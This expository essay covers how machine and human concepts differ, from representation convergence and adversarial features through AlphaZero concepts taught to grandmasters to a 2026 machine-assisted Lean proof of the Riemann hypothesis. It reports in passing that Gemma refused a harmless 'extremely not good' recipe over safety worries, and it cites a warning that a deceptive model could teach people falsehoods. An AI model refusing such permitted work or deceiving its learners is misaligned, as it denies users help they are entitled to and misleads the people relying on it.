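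Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the captions so that they no longer went with their pictures, and repeating the whole search for the best match. They counted similarity as real only if it exceeded what the shuffled captions produced. On one global measure, the correction reduced the correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to the vision models from 0.86 to 0.45, and the scores no longer rose systematically with model size. On the local measure, the correlation stayed at about 0.85.

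Better models are therefore increasingly similar in which things they place near each other, but there is little evidence that they are converging on the same overall arrangement. Even the distances between neighbours differ from model to model. Two models might both place a beagle next to a terrier but put dogs at different distances from wolves or sofas. Gröger and colleagues call the weaker claim, that models converge on neighbours, the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that this hypothesis leaves open how to interpret the weak global similarity, since models might have the same large-scale relations but different distances.

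The local results give some support to the optimistic view that human and machine concepts should converge because brains and machines learn from the same reality. But people took and captioned the pictures, so the test covers only things that people had already noticed and described.

Agreement between machines doesn't make a concept intelligible to people. A pattern that a hundred networks all rely on probably isn't an accident of one network's training, but people may still be unable to see it. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) uses as its main example images altered too slightly for people to notice, but enough to make an image classifier give the wrong answer.

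Such mistakes can come from patterns that really do help to tell categories apart, although critics have treated them as proof that the classifier never learned the concept. In 2019, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues altered pictures so that a classifier mistook, say, a dog for a cat, and labelled each picture with the classifier's answer. The labels looked wrong to people, but a new network trained only on these pictures recognised ordinary, unaltered ones far better than chance. The alterations must therefore have contained patterns that help to distinguish cats from dogs.

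This is one of the clearest cases of a machine-only distinction. People can't see the patterns, but they can measure them, produce them and predict their effect on a classifier. On the three levels of grasp, people can describe the distinction as a set of changes to pixels and use it with a computer's help, but they can't picture it. It may be an alien concept or just a texture too faint for people to see.

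### Why people and machines don't form a ranking

Chilson and Schwitzgebel define intelligence as the ability to use information to achieve goals in an environment. They think any way of weighing the huge number of goals and environments against one another is arbitrary. Suppose a person scores 9 at folding laundry and 3 at mental arithmetic, while a machine scores 4 and 10. If the two tasks count equally, the machine has the higher average, 7 to 6. If laundry counts three times as much as arithmetic, the person has the higher average, 7.5 to 5.5.

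Chilson and Schwitzgebel call human-like intelligence "familiar" and expect machines to have "strange" intelligence, which combines superhuman abilities with errors that few people would make. Such errors don't prove that a system is unintelligent, any more than optical illusions prove that people are. Chilson and Schwitzgebel also distinguish between outward familiarity, when a system acts as people do, and inward familiarity, when it uses the same mechanisms. VGG-16 was only outwardly familiar when it picked the same odd one out as people but relied on different dimensions.

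The argument doesn't rule out machines that surpass people in general. If a machine did better than people at every task, it would rank higher however the tasks were weighted. Its advantage could be very large, and ranking it above people would be reasonable even without an exact score.

Still, strange intelligence describes the measured differences better than Flatland does. The Sphere can perceive everything in the Square's world and more, because a plane is part of three-dimensional space. The concepts in these studies aren't nested like that, because each side had distinctions that the other made little use of, at least for this task. The language models separated livestock from other animals but lacked a dimension for red, while people had a dimension for red but didn't separate livestock from other animals.

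### What the tests could miss

People chose the objects in these experiments, all of which already had names, and the question to ask about them. *Disentangling objects' contextual associations from perceptual and conceptual attributes* describes a version of the odd-one-out task in which researchers tell volunteers to consider either appearance, use or where they would expect to find things. A milk carton might go with a brick for shape and with a fridge for location. A machine might group objects by something else that nobody thought to ask about.

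The analysis can find a distinction only if it affects the choices. If a network divides photographs of tomatoes into two types by a pattern people cannot see, it will still pair both types with milk when the third object is a table, and the pattern will not appear in the coordinates. The 66 dimensions also predicted the models' choices less well than people's, reaching about 95 per cent of the best possible accuracy for people, 87 per cent for GPT-3.5 and 86 per cent for Gemini. Machine-only concepts might explain some of that shortfall, but so might ordinary distinctions that the method handles badly.

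A model's answers can also match human judgments more closely than its internal activity does. Du and colleagues checked this with Qwen2-VL, a smaller model whose activations they could read. The similarities implied by its answers correlated with people's at 0.70, but those calculated from the activations in its visual part correlated at only 0.42. For Llama 3.1, which handles only text, the correlations were nearly equal, at 0.51 and 0.49. Researchers who can only question a closed model may therefore overestimate how closely its concepts resemble people's.

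Researchers could look for machine-only concepts by reversing the design. They would start with items that several machines sort the same way but people sort at random, and then test whether people can learn to sort them as the machines do. Such items might come from the altered pictures, or from a game like chess, which a machine can learn by playing against itself, without human examples or labels.

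## Attempts to teach people concepts found in machines

Eye doctors routinely examine photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, but until 2018 they did not know that such a photograph shows whether the patient is a man or a woman. That year Ryan Poplin and colleagues at Google trained a neural network to tell the difference. Given one photograph from a man and one from a woman, it would tell which was which about 97 per cent of the time, according to *Application of Deep Learning to Retinal-Image-Based Oculomics for Evaluation of Systemic Health*, a 2022 review. The network also estimated patients' ages with an average error of about three years.

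Two years later, Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020), in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, noted that nobody had yet replicated the result. Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, then replicated it, confirming that the photographs contain a real signal of sex, which doctors still could not see. Given a man's photograph and a woman's, their network would rank the pair correctly 93 per cent of the time, and it identified the sex correctly in 78.6 per cent of photographs from a separate collection.

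### Finding the cues

Researchers first looked for the signal with heat maps, which highlighted the blood vessels, the centre of the retina and the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. But a heat map shows only where to look. If it highlights a blood vessel, the network might be responding to the vessel's width, colour or branching.

Other researchers measured about 40 features of the retina directly and combined the ones that differed between men and women to identify a person's sex correctly 77.9 per cent of the time. Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues object in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method* (2023) that this work did not correct for the number of comparisons. With 40 tests at the usual 5 per cent level, about two would show a significant difference even if men's and women's eyes were identical.

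Delavari and colleagues used heat maps and similar images only as a source of ideas. They trained a network on 4,746 photographs, studied the images it produced, and wrote down 14 specific differences that might exist between male and female eyes. Nine of these held up in 100 new photographs, and five of those nine held up again in another 400. In men, the blood vessels have a greater total length, more branches and more junctions, and they cover more of the upper quarter of the retina nearest the temple. The area around the optic disc is also darker.

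They then taught these cues to 26 ophthalmologists. Before the lesson, they did no better than chance, and no better than 31 people with no training in eye medicine. After a brief lesson, the ophthalmologists' scores rose by 2.63 standard deviations, where statisticians count 0.8 as a large effect.

So people learned to describe and use a distinction that only machines had been able to draw. This was a fairly easy case, because doctors already had the concepts of a branch, a length and a dark patch, and only needed to learn that these are associated with a patient's sex. Delavari and colleagues confirmed the five cues by measuring photographs, so the network may not rely on them. One way to test this would be to darken the area around the disc in a photograph and see whether the network's answer changes.

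The same group has since looked for differences that could matter to patients. According to the University of British Columbia, they trained a network on nearly 3,000 photographs from people with diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina, and used heat maps to investigate whether the disease looks different in men and women. *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* (2025) explains that separate markers for each sex could help doctors detect the disease earlier.

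A signal can also become a medical marker before anyone can say what it consists of. Trofimova, Böttger and colleagues (2026), in *Deep learning aging marker from retinal images*, derive a marker of ageing from retinal photographs and connect it with clinical and genetic differences. Doctors can use such a marker by learning which illnesses go with it, much as they used body temperature before they understood fevers. Describing what the marker measures takes further work of the kind that Delavari and colleagues did.

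### The pendulum's unnamed variables

A double pendulum is a rod that swings from the end of another rod. Its state at any moment is described by four numbers, the angle and turning speed of each rod. In 2022, Boyuan Chen and colleagues at Columbia University trained a network to predict the next frames in videos of a double pendulum, without giving it any physics. They estimated from the network's activity that it needed 4.7 variables, close to the correct four, and then made it use four. Two of these roughly matched the angles of the rods. The researchers compared the other two with speeds, energies and various combinations of these but found no good match.

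There are endless ways to describe the same state with four numbers, so the unnamed variables are not necessarily evidence of physics that people cannot understand. If the rods are at 30 and 10 degrees, a network could store their sum, 40, and their difference, 20. Anyone could then recover the angles as (40 + 20)/2 = 30 and (40 − 20)/2 = 10. A network could also use much messier combinations, provided that no two states of the pendulum get the same four numbers. A physicist who knows both angles and both speeds already knows the whole state, so the unnamed variables cannot contain a fact about it that the physicist lacks.

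An unfamiliar set of variables might still be worth learning if it made the laws of motion simpler, just as the planets' paths become simpler when astronomers measure them from the sun. But training a network only to predict video does not specifically reward finding such a set.

### Looking for new concepts in AlphaZero

Chess is a better place to look for concepts that people lack, because machines have long played it better than any person. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned by playing against itself, without using any human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) reports that many concepts human players use can still be read from its network. Players had also picked up habits by studying its games, such as pushing the pawns at the edges of the board. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025),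 Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched the program for concepts that human players did not have, and tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

AlphaZero has two parts. A network takes in a position, suggests promising moves and estimates who is winning. A search then tries out those moves and the likely replies, uses the network to assess the positions that result, and settles on a preferred line of play. Schut and colleagues wanted to know what the preferred lines had that the rejected ones lacked. They proceeded as follows:

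1. Take a position, and record the line AlphaZero prefers and a clearly worse line from the same search.
2. Record the network's activation after each move in both lines. In the two layers they searched, this is a list of 16,384 numbers.
3. Look for a direction along which the better line has a higher reading than the worse line at every step.
4. Of all the directions that work, choose the one whose entries have the smallest total size, ignoring minus signs. This tends to leave most entries at zero.

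In an invented example, each activation has three numbers and each line is two moves long. The better line gives (2, 0, 3) then (3, 1, 3), and the worse line gives (1, 0, 3) then (1, 2, 3). The direction (1, 0, 0) gives readings of 2 and 3 for the better line, and 1 and 1 for the worse one. The better line is ahead by at least 1 at both steps, and no direction with smaller entries would achieve this. The published condition requires only that the better line is never behind, which a direction of all zeros would satisfy, so this example requires a gap. The first number therefore matters here, and the other two can be ignored.

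A good plan may also work by preventing something, so Schut and colleagues searched as well for directions along which the better line has a lower reading than the worse one. They added comparisons with worse lines that branch off a few moves later, which makes a direction less likely to reflect an accident of one comparison.

A direction found this way comes with no name or explanation. To see what it means, Schut and colleagues collected other positions in which the same direction separates AlphaZero's preferred line from a worse one. They turned these positions into puzzles, with AlphaZero's move as the solution.

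### Two filters

Most directions were useless for teaching because they captured something familiar or applied to only one position. Schut and colleagues began with positions where AlphaZero chose a different move from a slightly weaker version of itself, so that the better move was one it had learned late in training. They then applied two filters.

The first filter tested whether a concept could be taught to another machine. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished program in fewer than 20 per cent of the concept's puzzles. It trained on some of the puzzles and was then tested on others. Students trained this way improved considerably more than copies trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and reached a level that would otherwise have taken at least 10,000 rounds of AlphaZero's ordinary training.

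This stage removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. Schut and colleagues link that figure to the requirement that the student not already know the concept, so many of the rejected concepts may have been too familiar rather than too hard.

The second filter tested for novelty. Schut and colleagues ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from grandmasters' games through AlphaZero's network, and counted the independent directions in each set of activations. In one of the two layers, there were 8,269 for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for the human games. The human positions themselves were no less varied, so the difference seems to come from how the network represents them. A concept passed if the main directions from AlphaZero's games always reconstructed it better than the main directions from human games. This removed 27.1 per cent of the concepts left after the first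 filter. Out of every 1,000 candidates, about 24 passed the first filter and 17 or 18 passed both.

This measure of novelty is indirect. It shows that a pattern in AlphaZero's network is less typical of human games, but a grandmaster might know an idea well and seldom get the chance to use it. The grandmasters' results on their first attempt at the puzzles are therefore more direct evidence.

### Four grandmasters

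The players were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, who have all won world titles of one kind or another. As Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) explain in an earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, they worked at home in three stages:

- **Baseline.** For two hours, each player tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts.
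- **Study.** For one hour, the player went through the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines and some alternatives.
- **Test.** For two hours, the player tried new puzzles for the same concepts.

Nobody told the players what the concepts were or which puzzles went together. Puzzles were assigned at random to the first and last stages. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, unless the player's notes gave the wrong reasons for it. The scores are anonymous.

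| Player | Correct before study | Correct after study | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 | +6 |
| All | 13 of 52 | 24 of 52 | +21 |

All four players improved, and their combined score rose from 25 to 46 per cent. Of the 13 concepts, they improved on eight, stayed level on three and did worse on two. The 2025 paper prints Player 4's final score as 7 out of 15, but the percentages in both versions fit 7 out of 16.

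### A bishop that goes too far

In one baseline puzzle, White must decide where to put a bishop. The grandmaster chose a central square, following the standard advice to bring pieces out early and control the centre. AlphaZero chose a square two further along the same diagonal. Black can drive the bishop away from there by advancing a pawn, and it then retreats to the square the grandmaster chose.

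The pawn that Black advanced was sheltering the king, so White's move was not the waste it seems. A few moves later, AlphaZero's line gives up White's queen for a knight and a bishop, losing 9 points and gaining 6 by the usual count. White still stands better because Black's king is exposed, but would be lost if the pawn had not moved.

Grandmasters already knew about provoking a weakness and sacrificing a queen. They usually sacrifice the queen for an immediate gain, such as checkmate, while AlphaZero continues developing its pieces. After seeing the solution, one grandmaster called the bishop move "clever as it provokes h6", meaning the pawn's advance to that square.

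Other puzzles for this concept also combine quiet moves that improve a player's own pieces with tactics that exploit a weakness. The same grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles at baseline and two of the four new ones after studying. In one of these, the solution was a modest bishop move that pushed an enemy rook onto a passive square before White began play on the other side of the board.

### How much the grandmasters learned

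The biggest problem is that Schut and colleagues describe no control group for the grandmasters. The players may have done better because they had warmed up, or because an hour with AlphaZero's solutions had taught them to look for strange moves of any kind. Schut and colleagues accept that the second explanation is possible, but argue that players this strong look for unobvious moves anyway. Their experiment with machine students did include a control group, which trained on random positions and still improved somewhat. A stronger experiment would have other grandmasters spend an hour with AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles and then take the same final test.

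The statistical evidence is also weaker than it looks. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. The average matches the players' total gain of 11 puzzles across 13 concepts. But if the players improved on eight concepts and did worse on two, the standard error must be at least about 0.32. The gain would still be statistically significant by the usual test, but by a much smaller margin. Schut and colleagues present the study as a proof of concept.

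On the other hand, the scoring may have missed some learning. In the final stage, players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose another. They could also have good reasons to disagree with AlphaZero. In one drawn endgame, it chose a move that made the draw certain. A grandmaster called this "Practically definitely a wrong move", because other moves carried no risk and gave a human opponent the chance to make a mistake. AlphaZero treats all drawing moves as equally good. In another puzzle, a player feared that keeping the queens on the board might allow an attack, but AlphaZero had calculated a way to escape it. Teaching players concepts would not remove such differences, because they come from having other aims or less computing power.

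One player even seemed to get worse at a concept that involved playing for space on the board rather than winning back lost material. The player solved a puzzle of this kind at baseline, but in the final stage rejected AlphaZero's pawn advance because Black could reply with a rook move that seemed to keep the extra material. AlphaZero's line shows that the rook is badly placed there. Schut and colleagues think this concept may be inherently difficult and need more examples. Four examples and part of an hour is very little teaching, so the failure isn't evidence that the concept is alien.

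The teachability filter was meant to keep only concepts that a student could learn from examples, so any concept that could not be taught this way would have been removed before a grandmaster saw it. The results are decent evidence that people can learn some machine-only concepts, but they don't show how many of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn.

The grandmasters also seem to have learned to use a concept, at least some of the time, before anyone could fully describe it. Schut and colleagues admit that it isn't clear exactly what the puzzles for a concept have in common. To find out, they calculated which named concepts tend to occur alongside each new one, and the concept in the bishop puzzle tended to occur with gaining space and recapturing pieces. This narrows it down only a little, because their method linked 29 per cent of all possible pairs. People born blind are in a different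 position, because they can often describe and reason about colours that they cannot picture.

### Familiar concepts inside another chess network

In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025), Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues asked how far a chess network shares the concepts people already have. They studied a 270-million-weight network that plays at grandmaster level without search. For each of six concepts, such as control of the centre or a well-supported knight deep in enemy territory, they looked for a direction that separates positions with the concept from positions without it.

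In the early layers, such a direction gave the right answer up to about 85 per cent of the time. By the fifteenth of the 18 layers, this had fallen to between 50 and 65 per cent, where guessing would score 50. Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the network first represents chess as people do and moves towards "alien representations" as it gets closer to choosing a move.

Another explanation is that the late layers no longer need the concept. A player who has considered the centre and decided to push a pawn only has to remember which pawn. Schut and colleagues suggest something similar about AlphaZero, where one late layer that helps to estimate who is winning contains less information about individual pieces. They also found that strategic concepts from the same collection of test positions could still be detected easily, with 92 per cent accuracy, at the end of the main body of AlphaZero's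 network. The two studies measured accuracy differently, but the drift is evidently not a general rule. Even where a human concept fades, that doesn't show that an alien one has replaced it.

Lomasov and colleagues also tried positions from Chess960, a form of chess in which the back-row pieces start in a shuffled order, making memorised openings useless. The principles of good play are the same, so a network that had learned them should represent them the same way in both games. Experts chose and labelled 240 Chess960 positions, 40 for each concept. With the most accurate of three methods, directions found in ordinary chess were right for 82 per cent of ordinary positions and 74 per cent of Chess960 positions. Across all the methods and concepts, the drop ranged from 1 to 12 percentage points.

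They take this as a sign that the network relies on memorised patterns rather than understanding. The network does play Chess960 much worse than ordinary chess, which supports their view. But the directions may be partly at fault, because a direction fitted to ordinary positions can pick up whatever tends to accompany a concept there, such as a typical arrangement of pawns. Most of the accuracy also remained after the shuffle. The network's version of "control of the centre" seems to overlap a good deal with the human one but differ from it in places, much like the image network's version of "animal", which included cages and mesh.

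### New words for machine concepts

Giving a machine's concept the same name as a human one is misleading if the two only partly match. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) proposes that researchers coin new words instead. In 2017, OpenAI found a single neuron whose activity correlated with whether a text was positive or negative, and called it the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would call its concept something like "machine-sentiment", as a reminder that it probably differs from ordinary sentiment in ways nobody has worked out yet. New words would also help correct the bias that comes from searching a network with human labels.

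They argue that a good new word is neither too specific nor too general. People would hardly ever use a word for the exact position of the chairs around one table, and a word like "thing" tells them almost nothing. Once a word exists, people can combine it with others. They can say "houseboat" and "courthouse" because they have the word "house". They would struggle if they had to describe a house every time.

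Hewitt and colleagues accept that we may be able to describe any concept with existing words, but they argue that long descriptions are clumsy and hard to build on. That is a sensible reason to want new words. But if such descriptions are enough, understanding machines with our existing vocabulary is tedious rather than impossible, which is a much weaker claim than the one in their title.

Their method adds a made-up word to a language model's vocabulary and represents it, like any other word, as a list of numbers. The training examples are requests that contain the word, each with a preferred answer and a rejected one. Training adjusts only the word's numbers to make the preferred answers more likely, so the model behaves exactly as before whenever the word is absent.

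Hewitt and colleagues tried this with Gemma, a small Google model, in three experiments:

- **Length.** When they asked for answers of 400 to 600 or 600 to 1,000 words, Gemma never complied on the test questions. When they replaced "ensure" in the request with a new word trained on answers of the right length, it complied much more often.
- **Variety.** They asked Gemma again and again to guess a whole number from 1 to 9. Random guessing would find the right number within ten tries 69 per cent of the time, since 1 − (8/9)¹⁰ = 0.69. Gemma nearly always said 5 or 7, so even after 100 tries its chance was only about 20 per cent. A new word for "diverse" made its guesses much more varied.
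- **Quality.** Gemma scored its own answers out of 5, and the researchers trained a word on the difference between its favourites and the rest. Requests for answers that were extremely "good" in this sense produced an average score of 3.8, against 3.2 for "extremely not good". Asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely not good, Gemma refused, on the grounds that cooking with hazardous ingredients could cause harm.

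The first two experiments taught human concepts to a machine. Only the third tried to teach people a machine's concept, and it did not test whether anyone had learned Gemma's concept of "good". A label makes a concept easier to talk about, but people still have to work out what it refers to, as they would with a foreign word and no dictionary.

In a follow-up later in 2025, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt and others asked models to explain such words. They checked each explanation by putting it into a request in place of the new word and seeing whether the model behaved the same way. Some explanations that passed contained what they call machine-only synonyms, words that affect the model as the new word does but seem unrelated to it to people. An explanation that passes this check can therefore still be useless to a human reader, so only a test on people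 can show that it has taught them anything.

### Lessons by conversation

The grandmasters could study AlphaZero's lines but could not ask it questions. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, propose that language models teach people in conversation. The model would keep track of what a learner knows and finds confusing, and choose its next example accordingly. A chess player who understands sacrifices but struggles with slow manoeuvring would get different puzzles from one with the opposite problem. The proposal draws on the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's idea that people learn best from tasks slightly too hard for them to do alone.

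Researchers would test whether the lesson has worked by asking the learner to predict what the machine will do in new cases. If the lesson is about which answers a model rates highly, the learner predicts how the model would rate new answers. When researchers cannot check predictions against the machine, they would measure something the concept should improve, such as a player's chess rating.

This is a much better test than asking people whether they feel they understand, but the tester has to choose the cases carefully. If a model accepts 80 per cent of answers, a learner who always predicts acceptance will score 80 per cent and may have learned nothing. The learner might also be using a familiar concept that usually gives the same result. Somebody who thought the image network's dimension meant "animal" would do well until the test included a photograph of an empty cage. A good test would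 concentrate on cases where the machine's concept and the nearest human one give different results, and would compare the learner's scores before and after the lesson.

Kim and colleagues describe hypothetical lessons and have not yet run any. They warn that a model may be unable to explain its own behavior accurately. A deceptive model could also teach something false, so where safety is at stake they recommend other methods, such as tracing a network's computations directly. Because every conversation goes differently, they expect researchers to find it hard to repeat an experiment or to tell which part of a lesson helped.

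Testing on people is also slow and expensive, so Kim and colleagues suggest using language models in place of human learners while researchers develop the lessons. The AlphaZero study gives some idea of how reliable that would be. All 13 concepts had passed a test with a machine student, and the grandmasters improved on eight of them.

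## How mathematicians work beyond what they can picture, and the machine proofs of 2026

By 1852 a Swiss mathematician had worked out which regular figures exist in every number of dimensions, using only pencil and paper. Since then, mathematicians have kept proving things about spaces they can't picture. In November 2026 a machine helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, then the best-known open problem in mathematics. This presented a different difficulty, because nobody could explain the whole proof.

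### Six regular figures, then three

The Swiss mathematician Ludwig Schläfli found the six regular figures in four dimensions and showed that every higher dimension has only three. Most of the argument needs only angles. Three squares can meet at a corner of a cube because their angles add up to 270 degrees, which is less than 360. If they lie flat they leave a gap, and folding them into the third dimension closes it. In a regular four-dimensional figure, at least three identical solids must meet around each edge, and the angles between their faces must add up to less than 360 degrees so that folding them into the fourth dimension can close the gap.

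| Solid | Angle between faces | Number that can meet around an edge |
|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 70.5° | 3, 4 or 5 |
| Cube | 90° | 3 |
| Octahedron | 109.5° | 3 |
| Dodecahedron | 116.6° | 3 |
| Icosahedron | 138.2° | none |

That leaves six possibilities, and all six exist. In five dimensions, the pieces are the six four-dimensional figures. The simplest has an angle of 75.5 degrees, so three or four of them fit. The four-dimensional cube has an angle of 90 degrees, so three fit. The other four figures have angles of 120 degrees or more, so not even three fit. This gives three regular figures, and every higher dimension also has three.

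The Austrian Academy of Sciences rejected Schläfli's treatise because it was too long, and it did not appear in full until 1901, after his death. Meanwhile Alicia Boole Stott, who was a daughter of the logician George Boole and had no university education, found the six four-dimensional figures for herself. She worked out the solid slices that would appear as each figure passed through ordinary space, and built them out of cardboard.

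A four-dimensional cube that arrives corner first shows how such slices can be calculated. Its corners are the 16 lists of four zeros and ones, and each slice contains the points whose four numbers add up to the same total. When the total is 1, the slice has four corners (1000, 0100, 0010 and 0001) and is a tetrahedron. When it is 2, the slice has the six corners with two ones and is an octahedron. An observer would see a point grow into a tetrahedron, which would lose its corners until it became an octahedron, and would then see the same changes in reverse.

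Boole Stott did this for much harder figures, including the one bounded by 600 tetrahedra. The Dutch geometer Pieter Schoute had calculated some of the same slices, and her models agreed with his results. People who knew her thought she could see in four dimensions. Her answers were right whether or not she could, and people who can't picture four dimensions at all can still get right answers using Schläfli's angles.

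### Spheres in eight dimensions

In 2016 Maryna Viazovska proved which packing of equal spheres is densest in eight dimensions. The packing starts with a sphere centred at every point whose eight coordinates are whole numbers with an even sum. The nearest centres differ by 1 in two coordinates, so they are √2 apart. The point whose eight coordinates are all ½ lies √(8 × ¼) from the nearest centres, which is also √2. The gaps between the spheres are therefore exactly big enough to hold a second complete set of spheres. In three dimensions the same calculation gives √(3 × ¼), or about 0.87, which is far less than the √2 needed.

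This packing, called E8, has one centre per unit of volume, and each sphere touches 240 others. To prove that nothing beats it, Viazovska used a method that Henry Cohn and Noam Elkies had published in 2003. It requires a function *f* and its Fourier transform, a second function that describes *f* as a mixture of waves. The two must be equal and positive at the origin, *f* must never be positive at distances of √2 or more, and the transform must never be negative. For centres that form a repeating lattice, the argument runs as follows:

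1. Add up *f* at every centre, measured from one of them. All the others are at least √2 away, so the total is at most *f*(0).
2. A standard formula says that this total equals the number of centres per unit of volume, multiplied by a sum of values of the transform.
3. None of those values is negative, so their sum is at least the transform's value at the origin, which is also *f*(0).
4. The number of centres per unit of volume is therefore at most 1.

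A slightly longer argument covers packings without a lattice. Cohn and Elkies had strong numerical evidence that a suitable function existed, but nobody could write one down until Viazovska did. Her paper is about two dozen pages long. Within a week, she and four colleagues had also solved the problem in 24 dimensions.

Anyone can picture the three-dimensional problem with oranges, but it turned out to be much harder because there was no convenient function for it. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998. According to *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (Fukui, 2026), a history of how mathematicians accept proofs, it took some 250 pages and three gigabytes of computation. The referees reportedly said they were only 99 per cent certain of it.

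### What mathematicians say they imagine

The geometer William Thurston had a squint that left him without depth perception, and as a child he decided to practise visualisation every day. According to a memorial article in the *Notices of the American Mathematical Society*, when people asked how he saw in four or five dimensions, he said he did it the same way as in three, by reconstructing things from flat projections. Poincaré had made the same point about the retina, whose images are also flat.

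Terence Tao described a different approach on the website MathOverflow in 2010. He said there are many ways to think about high-dimensional spaces without visualising more than three dimensions. For example, changing the pixels in a picture is a way of moving around such a space. A box of gas or a long series of coin tosses can also represent one.

Tao's example is a ball in a high-dimensional space, where nearly all the volume lies close to the surface. The share in the outermost 1 per cent of the radius is 1 − 0.99ⁿ in n dimensions, or 3 per cent in three dimensions, 63 per cent in a hundred and 99.996 per cent in a thousand. This seems bizarre if we imagine an orange. It is much less surprising if we think of each point as a list of a thousand random measurements, because the average of many measurements is rarely far from its expected value, and neither is the point's distance from the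 centre. Tao wrote that, with theory and practice, this kind of intuition eventually merges with the spatial kind.

The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton advised his students to deal with a 14-dimensional space by visualising a three-dimensional one and saying "fourteen" to themselves very loudly.

These mathematicians are reporting what they notice about their own thinking, which may not be how they reach their results. None of them reports needing a new sense, and their accounts suggest that experts have intuitions about high dimensions that beginners lack, and that they build these from ordinary intuitions.

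### Seventeen million lines

The Riemann hypothesis concerns how regularly the prime numbers occur. There are 37,607,912,018 primes below a trillion, and a standard formula overestimates this by 38,263. The hypothesis implies that the error is less than about 1.1 million, and it implies similar limits for larger numbers. Bernhard Riemann stated it in 1859 in terms of the zeta function, whose inputs are points on a plane. He thought that every point where the function equals zero, apart from some well-understood exceptions, lies on one vertical line, at a horizontal position of ½.

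On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof consisted of 175,187 files written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check mathematical arguments. The only paper he published about it was a four-page note.

A Lean proof works like a program. A proof of "if A, then B" is a procedure that turns any proof of A into a proof of B, and a small program called the kernel checks that each procedure produces what it should. This check doesn't require understanding what A and B are about. People still have to make sure that the final statement means what they intend. Fukui describes how this nearly went wrong with the Riemann hypothesis. The zeta function has no value at the point 1, but Lean assigns one anyway, and an early version of the statement depended on it. If that value had been zero, the formal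 statement would have been false whether or not the hypothesis is true. The value is about −0.98, and the current version explicitly excludes the point 1.

The proof passed its checks within a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a joint statement endorsed by the Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative, expressed "full confidence" in the proof. Mathlib is Lean's shared library of mathematics, and experts had written and examined its version of the hypothesis before the proof existed. Two tools confirmed that this was the statement Alpöge had proved. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several independent checkers accepted it. One of these checkers finishes in under 28 minutes, according to Sutherland (2026), *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. A person who spent ten seconds on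 each of the 17.4 million lines, eight hours a day, would need more than 16 years.

So people knew that the hypothesis was true before they knew why. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, noted on 22 November that nobody, including its author, could explain the whole proof. Alpöge had said that a version in ordinary prose ran to over 250,000 pages, too long and unreadable to post. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reported that Alpöge admitted three days later that the figure was a joke, that the real length was 60,000 pages, and that he had made the text long on purpose. "I bet most is unnecessary in the end," Alpöge added.

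### Shortening it

He was soon proved right. On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with colleagues at Anthropic and with Claude, posted a far shorter Lean proof of the same theorems, in a compact edition and a readable one. Rubinstein, who checked the compact edition with six kernels, reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that it has about 76,000 lines and the readable edition about 300,000. Fukui puts the compact edition at 112,827 lines, including those that aren't code, which makes it about 150 times shorter than the original.

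In *Pruned or Rewritten?*, Takamatsu, Murakami and colleagues (2026) investigated how the proof became so much shorter. They took a version of 14.6 million lines, which volunteers had already tidied, and traced which of its definitions and lemmas the main theorems depended on, directly or indirectly. Deleting the others would have removed only 2.8 per cent of the lines taken up by definitions and lemmas. Yet the version now on the community's main page, based on Sernau's readable edition, has 478,591 lines, and hardly any of its 26,000 or so items match an earlier one in both name and statement.

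Nearly every part of the long proof was therefore in use, even though most of it was avoidable. Similarly, someone who works out 600 × 7 by adding 7 six hundred times uses every addition, but could have multiplied instead. Takamatsu and colleagues compared only the text, so they cannot say how many of the old ideas remain in different wording.

People are also reading the argument, though they haven't finished. Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page guide with the help of several AI models. It reduces the hardest step to 13 hypotheses but proves none of them outright. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026), a short derivation posted on 2 December, also leaves the central arithmetic estimate unproved. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* reports that hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear about the proof.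 Three others have proposed a public collaboration to write a version people can read. According to the notes to Sernau's proof, no mathematician has read it through.

The outline, at least, is clear. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides it into three stages:

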